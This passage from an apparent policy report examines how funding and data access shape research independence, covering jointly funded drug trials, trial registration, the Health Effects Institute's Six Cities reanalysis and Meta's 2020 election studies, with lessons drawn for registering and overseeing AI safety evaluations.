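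The figures most favorable to joint funding also need careful reading. Ramagopalan and colleagues found that jointly funded trials reported significant results less often than publicly funded ones, but the difference was no longer significant once they adjusted for each drug's stage of testing. In the data of Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, the funding effect was concentrated in drug trials, which made up 80% of the company-funded trials, 56% of the jointly funded ones and 38% of the non-profit ones. Among drug trials alone, the odds ratios were 1.36 for non-profit, 1.63 for joint and 2.41 for company funding, which puts joint funding in the middle, though nearer to non-profit. Across all trials, joint funding looked almost identical to non-profit funding, and a regression that adjusted for the type of treatment and outcome also put it close to non-profit funding.

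A study of 538 heart trials published from 2000 to early 2008, 17.1% of them jointly funded, found that neither the funder nor the authors' personal ties to companies seemed to affect the outcome, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Authors’ Self-Declared Financial Conflicts of Interest Do Not Impact the Results* (2013). Results were favourable in 60.5% of trials whose authors declared ties and 59.5% of the others. Since this study covers much the same ground as Ridker and Torres, the gap they found may depend on which trials a study includes. The same data show that publicly funded trials can still involve personal conflicts of interest. Authors declared ties such as consulting or owning shares in 21.5% of trials with no company money, 50% of jointly funded trials and 75% of company-funded trials.

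"Joint funding" also covers very different arrangements. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado put a trial in the mixed group whatever share each side paid, and they counted free drugs as company funding. A university trial that accepted donated pills would be grouped with one that the manufacturer designed and mostly paid for. None of these comparisons sorted trials by who chose the question, held the data or decided on publication. The comparisons support a modest expectation that jointly funded research will, on average, favour the company less than research it funds alone. They don't show whether the public partner restrained the company or whether joint funding and company-only funding went to different kinds of trials.

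### What trial registration changed

From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its researchers had entered it in a public register before it began. Each entry includes the primary outcome, the main result the trial will be judged on. A 2007 US law added a requirement to report results. Registration lets outsiders notice when a trial is never published or its primary outcome has changed, and mandatory reporting gives them the results even if no journal publishes them.

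Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all of those were published accurately. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) were also published accurately, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. The published trials still made the newer drugs look about a fifth more effective than they were, compared with a third for the older drugs.

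Six of the 15 negative trials on their list were never published, and the list gives no registry number for any of the six. The eight negative trials that do have a registry number were all published, although two appeared in a misleading form. So few trials prove little, and the unregistered ones may differ in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if registration made it harder to leave trials unpublished. Oostrom also found that the manufacturer's advantage was smaller among registered trials and after journals began to require registration. Attitudes to openness were changing in the same years, so registration may not be the only cause.

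Registration does little if nobody compares the paper with the register. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, a study of trials at German university hospitals, found that researchers had changed the primary outcome in the register in 47% of company-sponsored trials and 14% of others. When later changes are included, 161 trials had a changed outcome, and only two of the resulting papers mentioned it. Ramagopalan and colleagues found that trials whose outcome changed after completion had about 1.5 times the odds of a significant result, although some changes only corrected wording.

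Contracts seem to have improved less. Devji and Busse wrote in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) that agreements limiting academic authors' independence in publishing were still common. They also reported that drug and device companies funded six times as many trials as the US federal government, which leaves a researcher who dislikes a contract with few other funders.

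### Registering AI safety tests

AI evaluators could borrow the register fairly directly. Before testing a model, they would record the version, the tasks, the number of attempts the model gets, the scoring method and what result would count as a failure. Without such a record, a company can benefit from luck. If a safeguard passes an evaluation only half the time, a company that commissions five separate evaluations has a 97% chance of at least one pass, and it can publish that one.

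The register works well in medicine partly because drug trials are slow. An AI developer can often test its own model in an afternoon, so it may already know the result of a study before registering it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues' objection to preregistration applies here too. A register of AI evaluations would need to include the developer's own tests or rely on tests that the developer has never had access to. Turner and colleagues could check the journals only because the FDA already held all the results. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a public body that receives every safety evaluation a developer runs or pays for before a release, including those with unfavorable results.

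Some parts of the medical system would need to change for AI safety research. If evaluators published their tasks in advance, a developer could train its model to pass them, so evaluators would have to file their plans confidentially and publish them afterwards. Much safety work is also a search for failures nobody has thought of, which evaluators can't specify in a plan. They could still register that the search took place, how long it lasted and what access they had, so that nobody could hide a search that found something embarrassing.

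Registration would not fix a badly chosen measure. A model's refusal rate on a list of dangerous requests is a surrogate endpoint, like a regular heartbeat in a heart drug trial. It may be a poor predictor of what happens when a determined person spends a week trying to misuse the model. A company and an evaluator could register such a test, run it perfectly, report it in full, and still get a falsely reassuring result.

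Publication pressures may also differ between medicine and AI safety. A drug company wants to show that its product works, and journals may prefer such results too. An AI company that pays for a safety test usually hopes it will find no problems, while journals and reporters are likely to be more interested in a dangerous failure. These preferences may partly offset each other in AI, so the size of the funding effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in AI. A register would also have to catch evaluators who publish alarming results and leave out unremarkable ones.

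## The Health Effects Institute, funded by carmakers and the US government

Jointly funded drug trials were too varied to show whether a public partner restrains a company. The Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that funds research on air pollution and health, is a single arrangement with published rules and more than forty years of results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, says it provides half of the institute's core funds. Companies that make vehicles and engines provide the other half.

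A 1977 provision of the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a talk he gave as president of the Health Effects Institute, described what followed as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance anyone's understanding. The head of EPA and the companies' chief executives decided they needed a better way to get science they could trust, and the institute opened in 1980.

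### Who decides what

Sponsors renew their support every five years based on a research plan, and they fund a whole programme instead of picking studies. According to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, 24 manufacturers shared the cost with EPA, and the agency got $2 of research for each federal dollar. The institute's annual accounts give industry contributions as one total, so outsiders can't see how much each company pays.

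The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve the board's members, who cannot be affiliated with any sponsor. In effect, each side can veto people it considers partisan, which probably also keeps out the industry's fiercest critics. The board appoints the scientific committees without consulting the sponsors.

Sponsors have the most influence at the start. According to its *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), the Health Effects Institute consulted sponsors, along with other officials, companies, advocacy groups and researchers, for more than a year before settling the plan. Sponsors can also suggest topics and comment on draft calls for proposals. A research committee sets the final priorities, and from then on sponsors have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. Outside experts score the applications, the committee evaluates the highest-scoring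 ones, and the board approves the selection. The committee then follows each study through progress reports. If a study involves human subjects or could well affect regulation, an outside auditor also inspects it midway.

When the researchers finish, they must hand in a report of every analysis they performed. A review committee, separate from the one that picked and supervised the study, gets outside opinions on the report, asks for revisions and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which the institute publishes with the report. This separation makes sense because people who picked a study and supervised it for years have some of their own reputation at stake, and might be too lenient with weak work.

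The institute publishes all results, including those that show no effect, and releases the underlying data where confidentiality allows, so a sponsor can't suppress an unwelcome study, as drug companies could before trial registration. The institute also refuses to take positions on policy. Greenbaum said the board worried that people would read any later finding as support for a position it had already taken. This refusal makes the findings more credible but limits what the institute can say in public. It can report that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, but it won't tell legislators to tighten a limit.

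### Rechecking the Six Cities study

In 1997 the EPA set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. The agency relied partly on two studies. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. In the American Cancer Society study, Arden Pope and colleagues followed a much larger group from 1982 to 1989. Both found higher death rates in more polluted cities.

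Critics suspected that something other than particles explained the deaths. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), some argued that the researchers had not properly allowed for smoking, second-hand smoke or lack of exercise. Others said the researchers had measured pollution over too few years to reach firm conclusions about long-term exposure. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted other analysts to have the original data, but the researchers had promised their participants confidentiality. In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the institute to organize an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later asked the institute to include its study.

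The institute set the procedure before anyone saw a result. It appointed a panel of nine experts, which excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies but included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published criticisms of them. Thirteen teams applied to do the work. To judge conflicts of interest, the panel considered whether applicants had done research to promote a position on the particle limits, had close ties to the original researchers, or had helped write EPA's own review of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included industry experts commented on the analysis plan, and the institute also invited public comments.

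In March 1998 the institute, the panel, Krewski's team and the original researchers signed an agreement on the data, which the original researchers continued to own. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies afterwards. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments on the outcome, but they did none of the reanalysis.

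Auditors first checked a sample of the original records and found a few errors, none of which materially changed the results. The team then repeated the original calculations.

| Study | Adults followed | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk of death | Relative risk in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 8,111 | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

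A relative risk of 1.28 means that the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted of the six cities than in the least polluted, after adjustment for other factors.

Next the team tested whether the association would hold up. Adjusting for physical activity, lung function and marital status barely changed it. Nobody could audit the pollution measurements in the American Cancer Society study, so the team built a new set from historical data and got essentially the same results. But when the team accounted for the fall in particle levels during the Six Cities study, the association dropped substantially, though it remained statistically significant. In the American Cancer Society data, the association shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and again when the team included sulphur dioxide, a gas that was itself associated with deaths. The team concluded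 that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can establish a cause.

### Why carmakers accepted the result

The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the reanalysis a landmark, but the institute is judging its own work. The companies' continued funding is better evidence, because they were still supporting the institute 25 years after it confirmed a finding that supported limits on pollution from their engines.

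They would have found the result hard to reject because industry had called for the reanalysis, its experts had commented on the plan before anyone knew the outcome, and known critics of the original studies had overseen the work. The EPA was also going to review the particle limits in the following years, so discrediting the reanalysis would not have ended the dispute over them.

The result also probably bothered carmakers less than it might seem. Most sulphur dioxide in the United States came from power plants and factories, so the finding shifted some of the blame to industries that were not the institute's core sponsors. A reanalysis that singled out car exhaust would have been a harder test of the institute's independence.

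### Priorities, speed and caution

Sponsors could most easily bias the institute's agenda through the research plan, because they comment on it and then decide whether to pay for it. But in 1986 GAO was more concerned that the institute might pay too little attention to a sponsor's needs. EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to its current decisions, and GAO suggested more open dialogue to raise the number of relevant projects. Unlike the tobacco companies' council, the institute has spent much of its money studying the harm its sponsors' products may do. Its 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution worsens asthma in children, and a study it published in 2025 found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborns. Sponsors might still have steered it away from other topics without outsiders noticing.

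The complaint about slowness is easier to document. By June 1986 researchers had completed four of 49 projects, although GAO expected reports on 28 more that year. In slides published by the Health Effects Institute (2023), a speaker at its annual conference recalled a 1993 review that criticized the institute's "lack of relevance and timeliness". The reanalysis took more than three years from the Harvard dean's letter to the final report. The institute can start quickly. It called for research on air pollution and COVID-19 two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, but one study in that programme was still under review at the end of 2025. The audits and the second committee take time, but they also make the results hard to dismiss. That delay is tolerable for air quality limits that last for years, but an AI company might have replaced a model several times before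 a review committee finished with it.

Some of the institute's caution has suited its industry sponsors. In 1999 it judged that data on railroad workers could not support a numerical estimate of the cancer risk from diesel exhaust, although California had based its own estimate partly on those data, DieselNet reported. The engine makers' association had fought California's plan to list diesel exhaust as a toxic air contaminant, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The institute can defend its 1999 judgment as ordinary scientific restraint, and its reviewers were similarly careful about cause and effect in the reanalysis.

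That defence would be weaker if the institute overstated good news. *The Little Engine That Could*, an article from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, argues that the institute "overhyped" evidence that exhaust from newer diesel engines does not cause cancer. In the experiment, rats spent 16 hours a day, five days a week, for up to 30 months breathing exhaust from an engine that met 2007 standards (Health Effects Institute, 2016). This was a serious test, because exhaust from older engines had given rats tumours in many earlier studies and the new engine could have failed too. But a good result in rats from a new engine is weak evidence about the risk to people who live among older trucks. Two disputes over diesel are too few to show that funding affects the institute's conclusions. A better test would compare those conclusions with other researchers' conclusions on the same questions,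 as Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs.

### Federal money in 2025 and 2026

EPA awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). EPA's support for the core programme has since fallen, while its payments for a separate programme on energy production have risen.

| Revenue | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
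|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Total, including other sources | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

EPA's total payments therefore rose slightly. But if all the industry money went to the core programme, EPA's share of the two funders' contributions to it fell from 45% to 30%. The institute's accounts do not include a reason for the fall. Timing may explain it, because the five-year plan that the grants supported was ending. In the year to June 2025, the institute spent about $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell from $8.4 million to $5.9 million.

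Federal support looks less secure than these totals suggest. The Trump administration proposed cutting EPA's budget by 54.4% for fiscal year 2026, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025). E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported that the agency was breaking up its Office of Research and Development, one of the offices that sponsor the institute. The institute still published new research in 2026, and EPA's most recent scientific assessments of four major types of pollutant cite 38 of the institute's reports.

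A change in EPA's goals could do more damage than a smaller grant. In January 2026, 75 health, environmental and consumer groups wrote to the agency to oppose the weaker vehicle standards they expected it to propose, according to *Dozens of Public Interest Groups Send Letter to Trump EPA to Oppose* (2026). If the regulator and the carmakers both want looser rules, both may prefer research that finds little harm, and splitting the funding equally between them would not correct that.

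### What AI lacks

Equal funding helped protect the institute's independence because its two funders wanted different things. The EPA needed evidence that could withstand challenges from industry, and the companies wanted protection from rules based on poor evidence. A study biased towards one side would have hurt the other, which could object to board members and decline to renew its funding. Governments that co-fund AI safety research are less dependable opponents of AI companies, since many of them also want a strong national AI industry. In a pooled fund such as the Alignment Project, a philanthropy with no stake in AI sales might be a better counterweight to the companies, if it contributed enough money that its withdrawal would matter.

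The carmakers also could not expect to avoid regulation by withholding money from the institute. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review and update its air quality standards at fixed intervals using the available evidence, according to a separate GAO report on those standards. The law already required vehicle makers to test their emissions, so they would have had to pay for research either way. Greenbaum told an interviewer in Ghose's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust* that both sponsors paid because they could use the research to make decisions. No US agency has a comparable duty to set safety limits for AI models and revise them as evidence accumulates. AI companies can therefore reasonably hope that less research will lead to less regulation, or at least delay it. A compulsory levy on them would fund the research but would not require anyone to act on the results.

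It also helped Krewski's team that the disputed records belonged to Harvard and the American Cancer Society, not to the carmakers, and that the team could replace the pollution data it could not audit. AI companies hold the equivalent records themselves, so an AI safety institute on the same model would need an agreement, like the one of March 1998, requiring those companies to hand over the data.

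## Meta's 2020 election research with outside academics

In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, academics worked with Meta to run experiments on both platforms during the presidential election. Meta paid for the experiments and, unlike the carmakers that fund the Health Effects Institute, also owned the data the researchers needed. The academics set rules about money and publication to protect their independence, and an outside observer sat in on their meetings. His account makes the study an unusually well-documented case of access dependence.

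### Who made the decisions

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its 15 other academics. None of the 17 took money from Meta for the project. "It was crucial to our independence," Tucker said at the launch, according to Kurt Wagner (2020) in *Facebook enlists researchers to study its impact on 2020 election*.

Meta covered the cost of recruiting participants, paying them and collecting data. Foundations such as Hewlett and Knight, along with several universities, paid for extras such as research assistants and time off from teaching, according to Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The project was therefore co-funded, but the foundations had no role in designing or publishing the studies, so they could not act as a counterweight to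 Meta. The academics declined pay for this project, but the same paper notes that at least one co-author had disclosed other relationships that might be relevant.

| Decision | Who had the final word |
|---|---|
| Which academics took part | Stroud and Tucker |
| Which changes to the platforms the team could test | Meta |
| Analysis plan | Lead academic authors |
| Running the experiments and holding the raw data | Meta |
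| Code that prepared the raw data | Meta wrote it, and the academics had to approve it |
| Interpretation, text and publication | Lead academic authors, within limits Meta set on privacy and legal grounds |
| Order in which the team wrote the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the discussion |

The academics registered their analysis plans before the data became available, and Meta had no right to block a result. But because they refused to take money, they had less access to the data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. Stroud and Tucker's team rejected that arrangement, so they never had users' individual records on their own computers. They checked code and watched by screen share as Meta's researchers ran analyses.

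### What the experiments found

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three reported experiments that changed what users saw for about three months around the election and then surveyed them about politics. One outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced users' algorithmically ranked feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that polarization, political knowledge and turnout did not change significantly.

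Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Meta advertised it to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 consented. Without reshares, people saw less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization did not measurably change. They also knew less about current events, although this effect was no longer clear once the team weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users overall.

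The third experiment tested whether Facebook traps people in political echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 users. For some of them, Facebook pushed down posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics, which cut such content from 53.7% of what they saw to 36.2%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a shift that would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

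The fourth paper, a descriptive study of 208 million US users, found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw largely different political news and that most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) tested a more drastic change. The researchers studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a randomly chosen 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest were paid less to stay off for one week, so the groups differed by five weeks of use. Deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online. People who left Facebook knew less about general news but may also have believed fewer false stories. The effects on polarization, turnout and the election's perceived legitimacy were close to zero.

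A paper in December 2024 traced how posts spread and found that misinformation relied on a small minority of users, who tended to be older and more conservative. In April 2025, a working paper reported that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain from leaving Instagram was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The advertising study, published in a journal in March 2026, removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of some of its 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or campaign contributions.

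All of these experiments changed individuals' feeds or accounts while the rest of the country stayed the same. If Facebook has made politicians angrier or newspapers more sensational over the years, a person who leaves for six weeks is still exposed to them, so the experiment would miss even a large effect of this kind. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials are poorly suited to finding the causes of society-wide outcomes such as polarization. Allcott and colleagues listed the same limitation in the deactivation paper.

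### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project from June 2020 as its independent observer. He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. In an article for *Science* that accompanied the first papers, he called the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but wrote that the project was not a model for future work because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quoted his harsher conclusion that such independence "is not independent at all".

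These judgments are compatible because they concern different things. Wagner had little complaint about what the academics did with the data they received. His reservations were mostly about what they could ask for and what they knew to ask for, as he explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

Early on, some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization or helped people recognize false claims, but Meta refused. The team could remove reshares or reorder the feed. It could not look for a better design that Meta might then have come under pressure to adopt.

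In Wagner's most telling example, the lead researchers on one paper asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta declined to provide it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have that data, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have used network data. The academic objected that Meta had said no. Another team in the same project was using a different kind of network data. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. Wagner could not tell whether this was such a case or a misunderstanding, and he noted that Meta's researchers freely offered advice on methods.

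Meta may also have had evidence relevant to the choice of survey questions. According to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*, an internal Facebook study with a larger sample found that big changes to the algorithm had no effect on answers to general questions about well-being, and concluded that the company should ask about people's specific experiences instead. Most of the election project's headline results rest on general questions about political attitudes. It is unclear whether the academics knew about the internal study when they chose their measures.

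Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The academics agreed. The first wave of coverage therefore included headlines such as "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics". Wagner also gave innocent explanations for this order. Experiments are quicker to analyse because they require merging fewer sources of data, and leading journals favour them because they can establish causes. But the team could have started with a paper that broadly described political information on Facebook. Its lead author, an assistant professor, needed it for a tenure case.

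This is agenda bias, although Meta may not have intended it in ordering the papers. Iyer quotes Wagner's summary that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Preregistration could not have prevented it. As Heiss and Freiling (2026) point out in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, a company can still influence the research question or the data it provides when a study's plan is registered.

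### The emergency changes to the feed

Around the election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures to calm its platform. The public knows the details of only a few. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Some demoted posts that software classified as likely hate speech or incitement. Others targeted claims of voter fraud, or publishers that Facebook rated as low quality.

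Meta changed Facebook's ordinary algorithmic feed during the chronological-feed experiment, whose control group used that feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter to *Science* by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, argued that the change may have misled readers about how Facebook's algorithm normally behaves.

They used a separate Meta dataset of view counts for links that users had shared at least 100 times. They sorted more than a thousand news sources by an independent service's ratings of their factual reporting, then tracked views over the year around the experiment. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year. Ratings from a second service gave similar results.

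Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures could have contributed to that gap. It assumes that the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed. If they were in force for the whole experiment, the share under the normal algorithm would have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. If they began on election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the share would have been about 32% lower. Either way, the normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but by a smaller margin than Guess and colleagues reported.

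The 24% figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that the drop in their data doesn't coincide exactly with the experiment, and that they defined untrustworthy content differently. They also thought a surge of election misinformation might have affected their estimate. According to Jackson's dates, Facebook switched off several of the measures in late November or December and restored them only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The drop in Bagchi's data includes the period when those measures were off, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

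The original authors replied that their conclusions stood. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchros question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they agreed that readers should not apply the findings to algorithms from other periods. That is a fair reply about the statistics, but a general warning about other algorithms doesn't tell readers that Facebook's algorithm had changed during the study. *Science* published an editorial on the matter, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*.

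Accounts differ on what the academics knew. Facebook had announced publicly that it was changing its algorithm, but Wagner told the journal's editor that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely. Meta, which had 12 employees among the paper's authors, said it had been forthcoming. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, published later, criticizes the partnership because none of its original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The project's December 2024 paper did examine them, and its results support the idea that they mattered. Views of the largest cascades of misinformation fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election, around the time Facebook was introducing the measures.

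There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study. It had an obvious reason to make them anyway, and Bagchi's team praised the stricter feed. The random assignment is still valid, so the paper shows what happened when people switched from Facebook's feed of late 2020 to a chronological one, but not whether switching away from the normal feed would have reduced polarization. This problem affects the deactivation and advertising experiments less because they ended around election day, before most of the period in which Bagchi and colleagues saw the drop.

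Outside tests of AI systems could have the same problem. A developer may adjust a model's safeguards during a test for good reasons, and the testers may then report on a system that the public never uses. Bagchi and colleagues noted that the academics had to register their plans in advance, while Facebook did not have to register changes to its algorithm. An agreement with an AI company could require it to keep the tested version fixed, or at least to give the testers a dated list of changes.

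### How Meta presented the results

On the day the first papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He wrote that the experiments added to research that had found little sign that the platforms' main features "alone" cause harmful polarization, or that these features have "meaningful effects" on people's political views and behaviour. He acknowledged that the questions were not fully settled.

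The word "alone" made the first claim easy to defend, since hardly any serious critic blames polarization on social media alone. Readers could take the second claim to mean that the features had no such effects, which three-month experiments could not show. Wagner told Hendrix that *Science* had objected to Clegg's interpretation and that the journal was right. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* reports that Brendan Nyhan, who led the echo-chamber study, concluded more narrowly that some proposed fixes for social media may be less promising than people had hoped.

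Clegg also wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". In the same post, he said that Meta's researchers designed the studies with them. He quoted Wagner's summary of the findings but left out Wagner's verdict on the partnership.

The academics had expected something like this. They used their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. When Meta wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly and the company waited, but the academics could not influence the statement's content.

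The same thing happened in 2024, when Meta said the deactivation study was consistent with earlier ones in showing "little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". Matthew Gentzkow, a lead author, responded that the study could not show whether social media had caused polarization over a decade. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) argues that leaked company documents are stronger evidence than any of the experiments. Some of those documents indicated that staff had found ways to reduce the spread of polarizing material and that executives had often declined to use them.

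*Science*, like Meta, was accused of overselling the research. Its cover for the first papers described Meta's algorithms as "Wired to Split". *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* objects that the main support for this claim came from an analysis of whole websites, in which ranking appeared to separate liberals from conservatives. An analysis of individual links found no such effect. A site such as YouTube hosts both left-wing and right-wing material, so treating it as one source makes partisan videos look moderate.

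### Munger's objection

The political scientist Kevin Munger admired the experiments and doubted that they had taught anyone very much. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, published online in December 2024 and in print in 2025, he argues that they produced precise estimates that nobody knows how to apply elsewhere. Researchers normally find out whether a result generalizes by repeating the study. Nobody can repeat these, because the platforms have changed and Meta would have to agree. Instagram, for instance, moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, as Munger notes in an earlier essay, *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*

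Munger uses the deactivation study's estimate for Donald Trump's vote to show how much can depend on a statistical rule. Leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump by 0.026 units, with a p-value of 0.015, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers had committed in advance to using a Q-value, which corrects for the number of outcomes tested. The Q-value was 0.076, so the result officially counted as not significant. Munger regards an effect of that size as large enough to matter in a close election.

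He has a point about the reporting, because a reader who hears only "no significant effect" may conclude that the effect is zero. His point is much weaker as evidence of company influence, because the academics had the final say on the analysis plan, correcting for many tests is good practice, and the paper's abstract mentions the possible effect on Trump's vote. The rule made it more likely that the findings would suit Meta, but it would have done the same in a study without company money.

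Munger's complaint about definitions is also reasonable. He says the papers use "echo chamber" inconsistently, sometimes for exposure to like-minded sources and sometimes for the way social connections filter what people see, and a null result for one doesn't settle the other. He wants regulators to make platforms measure and disclose their own effects, since academics can't keep up with the changes. He puts the reported cost of the whole project at $20 million to $25 million, or about 0.02% of Meta's 2023 revenue, so the expense would hardly be an obstacle. But companies would still be producing the evidence about themselves, and somebody outside would have to check it.

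### How independent the academics were

The academics' independence over their findings seems to have held up well. They controlled the text and published results that Meta had no reason to welcome, such as the improvement in people's emotional state after they left Facebook. That improvement was smaller than in earlier experiments. A funding effect could explain the difference, but so could the far smaller number of participants in the earlier experiments. Small studies often overestimate effects because larger estimates are more likely to reach significance and get published. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

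Outsiders also have limited ways to check the results. Meta promised to deposit anonymized data in a university archive, which lets others repeat the analysis but not the steps Meta took to turn its raw records into that data. In the echo-chamber study, even the labels "liberal" and "conservative" came from Facebook's software, although the researchers compared them with what users said about themselves.

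The academics had much less independence in choosing their questions. They decided how to study the available topics, but Meta limited which interventions and data they could use. A larger share of outside funding would not have changed this, because Meta would still have controlled the platforms.

The academics' willingness to criticize Meta is easier to observe here than in most cases, because they contradicted the company in public and several had criticized it for years before joining. They were also in a good position to speak up. Wagner pointed out that most had secure jobs at universities that could pay for assistants and publicity, while researchers in many other countries could not afford to turn down a company's money. He added that the project drew on scholars connected with Social Science One, the earlier data-sharing scheme, who could be seen as already vetted by Meta. These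 conditions could have produced a selection effect, although the presence of known critics suggests that any selection was not very strict.

According to Hendrix and Barrett, Meta had no plans for a similar project around the 2024 election. That August, it shut down CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to track what was spreading on its platforms. Nothing suggests that Meta did this to punish the academics for their comments, but the contract protected little beyond the studies it covered. Tucker has since supported experiments that don't need a company's consent. In *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, Allen and Tucker discuss one in which a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Such tools can change what people see on their screens, but they don't give researchers access to a company's internal records.

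## What publication records show about technology companies' ties to researchers

Wagner observed the Meta election project from the inside, but it involved only 17 outside academics. To find out how common company ties are across a field, researchers use publication records. They choose a set of papers, trace the authors' links to companies, and compare papers with such links to papers without them.

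An author's employer is the easiest tie to trace, since papers print it near the title. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extracted this information from the PDFs of conference papers. Funding is harder to trace. Authors usually name their funders in the acknowledgements, but some forget, and a grant for a different project may not appear. A more thorough search also covers CVs, companies' lists of award winners, and past co-authors. Each extra source turns up more ties, including weaker ones, so two careful studies of the same papers can report very different rates of company ties.

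### The funding of AI ethics professors

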